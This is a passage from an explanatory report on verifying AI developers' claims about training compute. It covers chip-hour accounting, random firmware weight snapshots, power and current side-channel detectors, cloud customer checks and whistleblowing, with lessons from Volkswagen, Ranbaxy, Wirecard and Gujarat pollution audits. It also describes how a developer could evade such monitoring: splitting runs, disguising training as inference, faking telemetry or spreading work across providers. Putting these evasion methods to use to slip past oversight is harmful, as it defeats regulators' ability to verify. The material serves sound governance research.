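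## Can a developer prove that it ran no undeclared training?

No developer can currently prove that it ran no undeclared training. The closest it could come is an account of how all its chips were used over time. For the largest developers, the errors in such an account would be bigger than some of the runs a regulator wants to rule out. A smaller developer could come much closer to proof, because a large run would take up a noticeable share of its total chip time.

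### From records to chip-hours

Checking the records of declared runs more carefully can't reveal an undeclared one. Shavit encourages developers to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but acknowledges that this wouldn't prove they hadn't trained other models.

Compute accounting compares the chip-hours that the declared work required with the total available on the developer's chips. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, no such run took place on those chips.

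For a large developer, the unexplained share has to be tiny. In a year, 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation perform:

100,000 × 31,536,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

If the developer accounts for 99% of a total of 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, the remaining 1% is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to account for more than 99.2% of the total. That figure assumes the hidden run used the chips no more efficiently than the other runs did. At 60% utilisation, a hidden run of that size would need only about 0.5% of the chips' time.

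A developer with 8,000 chips is in a much better position. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 10% of its chips' time for the year, so it could leave 5% unexplained and still make a convincing case that no such run took place. A smaller fleet helps because accounting errors tend to grow with the number of chips, while the threshold stays fixed.

### How many checks are enough?

The large fleet runs for 876 million chip-hours a year, so a verifier could examine only a sample. If a share p of the items on a list would reveal undeclared training, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is:

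1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a given p, the size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a million chips as on 100,000. If p is only 0.1%, the chance with 300 checks falls to 26%.

The formula assumes that the list is complete, that the verifier chooses at random, and that the developer can't predict the choice or remove evidence beforehand. It also assumes that every check of a chip used for undeclared training detects that training. If a check detects it only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%. If the hidden run used only chips that aren't on the list, the chance is zero, however many checks the verifier makes.

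A violation of that size would probably have shown up in the inspection. How far finding nothing should reassure a regulator also depends on how likely the regulator thought cheating was beforehand, so a clean result doesn't mean that the developer is 95% likely to be honest.

### Shavit's chip-monitoring scheme

A verifier can't check what a chip did last March unless something recorded it at the time. Shavit proposes that the chips make this record themselves. At random moments, on average once every ten days in his calculations, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly stop the chip and copy the weights in its memory. The developer would store the copy. The firmware would keep the copy's hash on the chip, or sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights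 just before each copy.

Inspectors would pick chips at random from a directory of owners, then visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site. They would check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.

The developer would then have to account for each hash with a training transcript. One chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but the fragment contains millions or billions of numbers, and any other training run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. The two sides would test the transcript on a cluster they both trust, using methods like those described earlier. A fragment that matches no valid transcript would be evidence of undeclared training.

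Finally, governments would track chips from the factory to each owner, so that a developer couldn't secretly stockpile them. Shavit thinks this is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

He calculates the number of inspections with a version of the sampling formula. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips does a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. At full speed this takes about 3,800 H100s, or 3.8% of the fleet. At one snapshot every ten days, about 95% of those chips will have recorded at least one. Each inspected chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of revealing the run, and 63 inspections a month give:

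1 − (1 − 0.036)^63 ≈ 0.90

| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year for 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures are all for a 90% chance of detecting a run within a month of its end. Training for longer on fewer chips barely helps the developer, because inspectors return every month. However, a snapshot is incriminating only if the model had already passed the limit when the chip took it. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, unless the verifier plans for a lower limit.

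Shavit estimates that catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate now looks low because the number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips, and Baker and colleagues cite a study that put Nvidia's shipments of data-centre chips at nearly 4 million in 2023 alone.

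The scheme has running costs too. Training has to pause for snapshots, the developer has to store checkpoints that may each take up terabytes, and someone has to pay for the retraining tests. Shavit doesn't estimate the total, but says developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one.

Several parts of the scheme don't exist yet:

- The tests for forged transcripts are still not provably secure.
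- Firmware can't reliably tell which part of the memory holds the weights, or whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.
- Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. As a guide to the cost of replacing them, Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
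- Somebody has to set up the directory and keep it up to date as owners sell, move and scrap chips.

Security features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting programs and keys. Shavit expects a determined state to defeat such features if it physically possesses the chips, so his scheme includes physical inspections for damage.

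### Hidden runs in declared data centres

In their "six layers" report, Baker and colleagues separate hidden runs in known data centres from hidden data centres, because the two need different evidence. A developer could do half of a forbidden run in a known data centre and half in a hidden one, staying under the limit for each. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest halving both limits.

Baker and colleagues propose attaching sensors to the chips in declared data centres. An electricity meter on each server can show how many hours its chips were active. The verifier then estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and compares that with the measured hours.

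The result is very sensitive to utilisation. Suppose the large fleet's declared work is 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation. The work then accounts for all 876 million chip-hours. But if the developer actually achieved 41%, the work took only about 855 million chip-hours. The other 21 million would be enough for a hidden run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold.

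A cautious verifier could assume 45% utilisation instead. An honest developer that achieved only 40% would then appear to have 97 million unexplained chip-hours, or 11% of its total. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice, and perhaps help the developer reach it. This would reduce the error, but is unlikely to bring it below 1%.

The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, but the electricity used per operation depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the weather. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which is more than the margin in the fleet calculation. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction isn't a major concern. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, a limit of 10^26 FLOP, or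 8% of the year's computation, is therefore far more realistic than a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

Sensors might also show what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which researchers measured the current to a single Nvidia H200 with a coil around the power cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier separated training, inference (using a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, none of which it had seen before, but did less well against the fourth.

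*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that uses readings the chips already report, so it needs no extra equipment and doesn't slow the work. The dataset has 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. But the developer controls the software that passes on these readings, and the H200 researchers warn that the developer could fake or replay them. An external sensor provides much better evidence for a verifier that doesn't trust the developer.

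A single power meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper than thousands of sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular rhythm in power use that repeated training updates produce. The researchers also estimate what it would cost an operator to defeat it. All the power data came from a simulation, so the method still needs testing at a real data centre.

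Even an accurate detector can raise as many false alarms as true ones, because hidden training is presumably rare. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 recordings and 10 contain hidden training. A detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 10 true alarms and about 10 false ones. That many false alarms is acceptable if an alarm leads to a request for the job log, but not if it leads straight to a fine.

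The larger problem is that most of these tests look for training where the developer has declared something else. An AI company's data centres do a great deal of declared training, so detecting training there doesn't show that any of it was undeclared. The verifier would need to know whether a chip is doing the particular job the developer declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this using the current that the chip draws. But the largest runs use many thousands of chips, and nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on a real run of that size.

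*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier record a hash and a timestamp for all network traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs account for all of that traffic. This would make it hard to bring in an undeclared dataset or send out undeclared weights, although someone could still carry them on a drive.

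Baker and colleagues would go further and tap a random sample of the traffic between chips. That should reveal much more about each job, but the most thorough version needs redesigned hardware, and the verifier can't read encrypted traffic without the key.

### Hidden data centres

A developer that wants to hide a whole run has to rent chips or own them. Renting leaves records with the cloud provider, so Erben and colleagues suggest requiring providers to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. A provider might record who ultimately owns the customer and what the customer wants the chips for. Biden's executive order required American cloud providers to do this for foreign customers that trained very capable models.

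*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer can spread its work over several providers or countries. For example, the 7 million chip-hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP could come from seven providers, each renting out about 1,400 chips for a month. None of them would see anything unusual. A regulator could notice the total only if it received all seven reports and could tell that they were about the same customer.

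Erben and colleagues propose mapping large clusters of developer-owned chips, using public statements, compulsory reports and chip makers' sales records. Companies sometimes volunteer this information, as Meta did when it announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. The American order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A useful map would need a much lower threshold, because the hypothetical developer with 8,000 chips came close to 10^25 FLOP in a month on a cluster far too small to report.

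Satellites, infrared cameras and electricity data can help find an unreported cluster. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, while 8,000 draw under 6, so the smaller cluster is much easier to disguise as something else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images only a supplement, since a state could put a data centre underground or underwater.

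For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Suppose factory records show that a developer bought 100,000 chips, but the developer has moved 8,000 of them to a secret site. An inspector who asks to see 50 randomly chosen chips in their declared racks has a 98% chance of asking for at least one that isn't there. The inspector has to see them immediately and in place, because with a week's notice the developer could return the missing chips to their racks.

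The European Commission would struggle to do much of this alone. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres, and most large clusters and chip vendors, are outside Europe. To make foreign cloud providers identify their customers, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get other governments, above all the American one, to co-operate. Erben and colleagues consider monitoring without a company's consent intrusive, and perhaps suitable only as a last resort against developers suspected of persistent fraud.

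The Commission has a narrower question to answer than a treaty inspector, because the AI Act covers models on the EU market. It can start with the models on sale and look for companies that have large clusters but have not notified it of any models. A hidden run that never leads to a European product is outside its remit. But a developer could use a hidden model to write training data for a declared one, and the Commission would have little chance of finding out without a tip.

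### What employees know

Large training runs need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Researchers, managers and data-centre operators could know about a hidden run in a declared data centre. If the data centre itself is hidden, its builders, guards, suppliers and accountants might know as well. Whistleblowers can reveal either kind of hidden run without any new technology.

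The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how strong employees' silence is as evidence that there was no hidden run. If 50 people know about a hidden run and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. If only five people know, it is 23%. The 5% is an invented figure, and the formula assumes that people decide independently. Because they share an employer and may fear the same government, their silence is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

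Many people who worked on an undeclared run may also not realise it was undeclared. An engineer knows that the job ran in April, but not what the legal department told the regulator. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees privately read the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. In countries where the state might watch their computers, employees could make routine visits to an office that the verifier controls. If everyone went and stayed for the same length of time, the visits wouldn't reveal who had reported a problem.

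Paying whistleblowers can also help. The SEC, the American securities regulator, pays them 10% to 30% of the fines their tips lead to, and in 2023 it awarded about $600 million. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for tips that someone can confirm independently. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies existing EU whistleblower protections, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether these are enough.

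A developer can tell fewer people about undeclared training, or tell only the most loyal. It may also eventually need fewer people, because AI systems are taking over some of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres.

### Small, distributed and inference-heavy training

Small runs fall outside all these schemes. Baker and colleagues cover only work that takes thousands of chips several months. Shavit considers it unethical to enforce rules on small-scale training through hardware, because that would mean policing people's own computers. His scheme also can't detect runs small enough to be done on older or unregistered chips.

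This matters most for claims about data. Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips fine-tuned its model of 250 billion weights on 100,000 pirated novels of 120,000 tokens each. This would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 · P · D formula, or about 13,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, which is 0.0014% of the chip-hours available to the fleet in a year. No accounting of chip time could reveal it, so the verifier would have to find it by testing the finished model's history.

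Searching for large sites is less effective when training is distributed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on a large run, so a verifier might have to monitor even fairly small ones. Shavit's scheme is less affected because it samples chips wherever they are. But several companies could still contribute a few chips each, and inspecting any one company would probably find nothing. Shavit's answer is to treat all the world's chips as a single stock, but then only the largest runs are practical to detect.

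A developer could also train on consumer chips, which no directory would cover. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exchanges data at 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. That makes large runs slower and more expensive, but perhaps still possible.

Tests that distinguish training from inference can miss reinforcement learning. If 90% of a run's chip-hours go into generating answers, most of its chips are doing inference and will look as if they are serving customers. One proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that text can pass between them but the much larger updates for training can't. This would hinder ordinary distributed training, but the answers used in reinforcement learning are text, so they could still reach a separate training cluster.

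Snapshots of memory would be more useful here, because a chip holds a model's weights whether it is training the model or running it. Shavit suggests checking the weights on inference chips in the same way as those on training chips. The developer would then have to explain where the weights on the inference chips came from.

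## What do emissions, drug and financial records teach about self-reporting?

Regulators in other industries have decades of experience with companies that report falsely on themselves. Many false reports went unchallenged because the company chose its own auditor, could predict the inspection, or supplied the supposedly independent evidence. They usually came to light when someone obtained evidence the company didn't control or an employee spoke up. AI regulators can copy much of what worked, but outsiders have much less to measure in AI training.

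### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have their emissions audited. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant originally hired its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. Taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

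Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board on 473 plants. They applied four new rules to about half of them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
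- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
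| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of particle readings above the limit, while the backchecks found 59%. Auditors also reported that some very clean plants only narrowly complied, probably because making up a safe number was cheaper than measuring. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

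The plants also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which slightly overstates the result for air. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

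The researchers tested the four rules as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the rules depend on each other. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it, and without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped.

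Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But 3ie, which supported the study, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board still wasn't rechecking auditors' work on site. Software could handle the parts the board had adopted, but rechecks required people to visit factories. The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but kept letting companies certify their own compliance.

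Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, and other states may follow. A regulator could assign the auditors, collect a fixed fee from each developer, and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. The fee would have to cover the tests. Retraining 1% of the invented 8,000-chip run takes 57,600 chip-hours, which would cost about $115,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If developers could choose their own auditors, an auditor that skipped the retraining could easily charge less than one that did it.

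Random assignment would work less well for AI because there are so few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Perhaps only a handful of firms could audit a very large training run, so each would expect to audit the same developers again and might hope to sell them other services. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of Chinese cities, illustrates the danger of such sales. The firms that ran the cities' air monitoring stations were assigned to them, apparently without regard to the cities' characteristics, yet air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm. The study's title suggests that these contracts gave cities influence over the firms. American law already restricts what other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and AI auditors would need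 a similar rule.

### Checks that a company can predict

Gujarat's auditors knew that a fifth of their readings would be rechecked, but not which ones. American air monitoring is often predictable. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for airborne particles that every county has to meet. Many stations collect the particles on filters that staff handle by hand, and sample only every sixth day to save money. The agency estimated in 1993 that a station on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that sampled daily. It publishes the sampling dates for the whole year in advance.

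*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used thirteen years of satellite measurements to compare the air on sampling days and other days around stations that sampled one day in six. The air contained 1.6% fewer particles on sampling days. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had been clean. Zou found no gap around stations that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared when a station closed.

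A single factory has little reason to cut its emissions for a day, because the EPA judges the county as a whole. Local governments have more reason, since a county that fails faces stricter rules for industry and can lose federal road money. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely on sampling days to issue a public air quality warning asking residents to pollute less. This suggests that officials helped coordinate the reductions, though it doesn't prove they intended to mislead anyone.

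Local governments can also switch a monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down on days when the local government had forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed this pattern. Their method treats missing data as evidence, and a verifier could apply it to training logs. If a developer's logging server often failed in weeks when its data centre drew unusually high power, the verifier would have good reason to ask what was running.

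Carmakers run new models through a published sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory and report the results to the EPA, which repeats some of the tests. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised this sequence and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers later improved the software by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

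The laboratory results accurately recorded what came out of the exhaust pipe during the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States before outsiders exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on real roads. West Virginia University published the measurements in March 2014 in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Volkswagen staff then spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations. In September 2015, the EPA formally accused the company and, a week later, announced that it would screen cars for such software (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the fraud.

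An AI regulator that inspected a data centre in the first week of every quarter would leave the developer about twelve weeks between inspections. In that time, 8,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Shavit's scheme for monitoring chips avoids this predictability by taking snapshots at random moments. The European Commission can't easily surprise developers, because its main tools, requests for information and model evaluations, give them notice.

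### What a drug company's audit trail reveals

Drug manufacturers record how they made each batch and how it performed in laboratory tests. They do most of the testing themselves, and inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit the factories to examine the records. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) noted that the FDA had sent a growing number of warning letters about unreliable data since 2014. FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said in 2018 that manufacturing data should be "complete, consistent, and accurate", according to DCAT's *FDA Takes Steps to Improve Oversight of Data Integrity*. This standard covers both completeness and correctness, as nuclear inspectors use those terms.

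FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency interprets its rules on good manufacturing practice. Three of its expectations would carry over easily to AI training:

- Staff record each step when they perform it. They can't write a result on scrap paper, copy it into the official record later and throw the paper away.
- Computer systems keep an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when.
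- The company keeps the original data or a true copy. A printed graph isn't enough if an inspector would need the electronic file to recalculate the result.

Suppose a tablet should contain at least 95% of the stated dose. A technician measures 91%, deletes the result, tests another tablet and gets 96%. The final report contains only the 96%, but the audit trail shows both tests and the deletion. It doesn't show whether the second sample really came from the same batch. The conduct that Alston & Bird list from the warning letters shows how far an audit trail can help:

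| Conduct | What an audit trail can reveal | Possible equivalent in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding or not reporting failed tests | The tests and any deletions, if the company used the logged system | Deleting a job from the list of declared runs |
| "Testing into compliance", or repeating a test until it passes | The repeated tests | Recalculating compute with different assumptions until it is below a threshold |
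| Switching off the audit trail during an inspection | Sometimes the change of setting, or a gap in the log | Stopping the job logger |
| Running "unofficial" tests | Nothing, if the test ran on a separate system | Training on a cluster outside the normal job system |
| Signing for a review that someone else did | Only which account signed | An executive signing figures that nobody checked |
| Recording work that never happened | When someone typed the entry, but not that it is false | Claiming to have filtered a dataset |

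An audit trail also needs a reader. If inspectors look only at the final reports, a log with a thousand suspicious deletions protects nobody.

The case of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, shows why it matters when a record was made. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013. The subsidiary admitted selling substandard drugs from two Indian factories, failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA (Florence, Luce and colleagues, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013). It paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

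Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps. A company stores samples and tests them at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy admitted that it had tested some batches weeks or months after the dates it reported, and that it had done some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. An inspector could have noticed this by comparing the reported dates with the instrument's log, but the company's year-end summary would have looked regular.

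A training log could provide the same protection if the software hashed and timestamped each entry on the day it was made. A developer that reconstructed its compute figures a year later would then have no matching timestamps. The log still wouldn't reveal a false dataset label.

Keeping the originals would cost little compared with training. A checkpoint that includes the running averages needed for retraining might take 14 bytes per weight, or 3.5 terabytes for the invented model with 250 billion weights. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 100 such checkpoints (350 terabytes) would cost $84,000 a year. That is less than 1% of the cost of training, which would be about $11.5 million for 5.76 million chip-hours at $2 each. Storing the training data would add to the cost, and the developer would have to protect all of it from thieves, which may be a stronger objection than the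 price.

### Asking the bank directly

Financial auditors face a similar problem with cash. A company could have forged the bank statement it shows its auditor, so the auditor writes to the bank, using contact details it found independently, and asks the bank to reply directly to the auditor. The auditor can also ask the bank about other accounts and loans that the company didn't mention.

Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can happen without reliable confirmation. It claimed to hold €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in Asian bank accounts that trustees managed. Its auditor, EY, approved its financial statements for about a decade. For several years, EY reportedly relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, and didn't get confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money.

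By 2020, the money was supposed to be in two banks in the Philippines. The paperwork had seemed consistent for years, but when asked, both banks said that Wirecard wasn't a customer and that the documents naming them were false. EY refused to approve the latest accounts, and on 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that the €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, has since tightened its rules. For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors generally have to confirm a company's cash with whoever holds it or look it up directly in the holder's records. They must also control the requests and replies so that the company can't intercept or alter them.

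A regulator can question a developer's cloud provider in the same way, and should ask about every account the developer holds, not only the one it declared. It can also ask data suppliers to confirm what they sold, which would help catch the false labels that retraining can't detect. But outside confirmation is only useful if it comes from someone independent, as the case of Wirecard's trustee shows, and some cloud providers have close ties to the developers they serve.

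### A proof of reserves that leaves out debts

A cryptocurrency exchange holds coins for its customers, much as a bank holds deposits. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 without enough money to repay its customers, many rivals published a "proof of reserves" to reassure their own. To produce one, an exchange signs a message with the private keys to its wallets, which shows that it controls those wallets. Anyone can then look up the coins in them on a blockchain, the public ledger of transactions.

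To show how much it owes customers, the exchange can build a Merkle tree in which each entry also carries an amount. Suppose four customers have deposited 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins:

(A, 10) + (B, 20) → 30

(C, 30) + (D, 40) → 70

30 + 70 → total 100

Customer B receives A's hash and amount, and the combined hash and amount for C and D. With these, B can check that the published total includes her 20 coins. If the exchange controls 110 coins, it appears to have more than enough to cover that total.

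But suppose the exchange has also borrowed 50 coins from a lender. It owes 150 and holds 110, so it can't pay everyone. Every signature and hash is still valid, but the tree leaves out the lender's claim. The exchange might have borrowed the coins for a week to make its wallets look full. In March 2023, the PCAOB warned investors that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits and don't cover all of an exchange's liabilities or show whether it borrowed the assets.

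The exchange could also leave out customer D and publish a total of 60. Only D would notice, because she knows that she deposited 40 coins. If an exchange omitted 50 of its 10,000 customers and a random 500 checked their entries, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one of the 500 had been omitted. But a dishonest exchange would omit customers who are unlikely to check, such as those who haven't logged in for years.

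A signed manifest of training data has the same weakness as the exchange's list of debts, because the developer decides what goes into it. The manifest is also harder to check. D can prove that she made a deposit, so her absence from the list is evidence of fraud, but most authors who find their book missing from the manifest can't tell whether the developer hid it or never had it. Unlike the owners of pirated books, companies that sold data to the developer can prove what they supplied, so a regulator could invite them to check their entries.

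### Executives and whistleblowers

Fining a company may not deter the people who write its records, since shareholders pay the fine. The Justice Department charged six Volkswagen executives and employees as well as the company. It believed that five of them were in Germany, where an American court could not easily try them. The sixth, Oliver Schmidt, was arrested in Miami and later received a seven-year sentence. Prosecutors could face the same difficulty with a developer that has staff in several countries.

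Under America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. American drug law can also hold managers responsible for violations they didn't know about. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Park* (1975), prosecutors can convict a manager of a minor offence for failing to prevent a violation that he had the authority to prevent.

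By contrast, the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider. A law could require the engineer in charge of each run to sign its record and a senior executive to sign the declaration that the list of runs is complete. The executive would then have a personal reason to ask whether the list covered every cluster. It would also be harder to blame a false total on a junior employee who had seen only part of the work.

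Personal liability can also encourage a cover-up. The Justice Department says that when Volkswagen engineers explained the cheating software to two senior managers in 2012, the managers encouraged them to keep concealing it. Staff also destroyed documents, and the company later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, conspiracy and making false statements to import the cars, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*. Copies or hashes held outside the company would make this kind of document destruction easier to detect.

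The case against Ranbaxy began with Dinesh Thakur, a former manager, who first contacted the FDA in 2005. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (Eban, 2013) reported that the court unsealed his whistleblower lawsuit on the day of the company's plea. Thakur received about $48.6 million from the settlement. The case took eight years even with an informed witness. An AI regulator that took that long would be investigating a model that the developer had probably replaced several times.

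### What outsiders can measure

An outsider can compare a company's emissions, drug or financial records with other evidence, but for AI training records such evidence often doesn't exist or is available only while the chips are running.

| Self-reported record | Outside evidence | Nearest equivalent for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| A factory's emissions | A fresh sample from the chimney or drain | Power and network measurements during the run |
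| A car's emissions | A road test of any car on sale | Tests of the released model, which show its behaviour but not its compute |
| A drug's quality | Samples that the maker has to keep from each batch | Checkpoints, if the developer kept them |
| A company's cash | The bank's own records | The cloud provider's records, if the developer rents its chips |
| An exchange's debts to customers | Customers' knowledge of their deposits | Data suppliers' records of what they sold |

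A factory that pollutes today will probably still be polluting in two weeks, so a backcheck ten days after an audit measures roughly the same thing. Ten days after a training run ends, the same chips may be in use for answering customers' questions, so a backcheck might find no sign of the run. Zou could study air pollution years later because a satellite had photographed it every day for other purposes, but no public archive keeps a comparable record of the work done inside data centres.

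Financial records have another advantage as evidence, because a payment appears in both the sender's records and the recipient's, and an auditor can compare the two. Much of training, by contrast, takes place inside a single company. When a developer runs its own data centres and collects its own data from the web, there is no outside supplier of computing or data whose records could be checked against the developer's.

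Gujarat's board also had many similar plants to compare. When 73% of the particle readings fell just below the limit, the pattern alone was suspicious, and the backchecks confirmed that auditors were making numbers up. An AI regulator could look for declared totals that cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, but with perhaps a dozen developers it would need much more evidence than a pattern. A developer can also legitimately plan a smaller run to stay below a threshold, so an honest total might fall just below it.

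AI training is easier to check than pollution in one respect, because a verifier with the original data, code and checkpoints can repeat part of a past run, while nobody can recreate past emissions. Keeping these originals is therefore more valuable in AI than in most of the industries where it is already required. Regulators would have to require it before a run starts, because a verifier can't repeat the training if the developer has kept only the final weights.

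## How does proof between rival states differ from proof to a regulator?

A regulator can work with fairly weak records because it can demand more records and punish lies. A rival state can do neither without the other side's co-operation, so it needs evidence that the other government couldn't have faked. Nuclear inspectors learned this in the early 1990s, when Iraq and North Korea gave them false declarations. The United States and China set up a new official dialogue on AI in 2026, but neither government mentions verification in its public account of it.

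### The two settings

Shavit describes domestic and international oversight as the same technical problem. In both, a party may gain from breaking a rule, but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. They differ in what the verifier can do about a violation.

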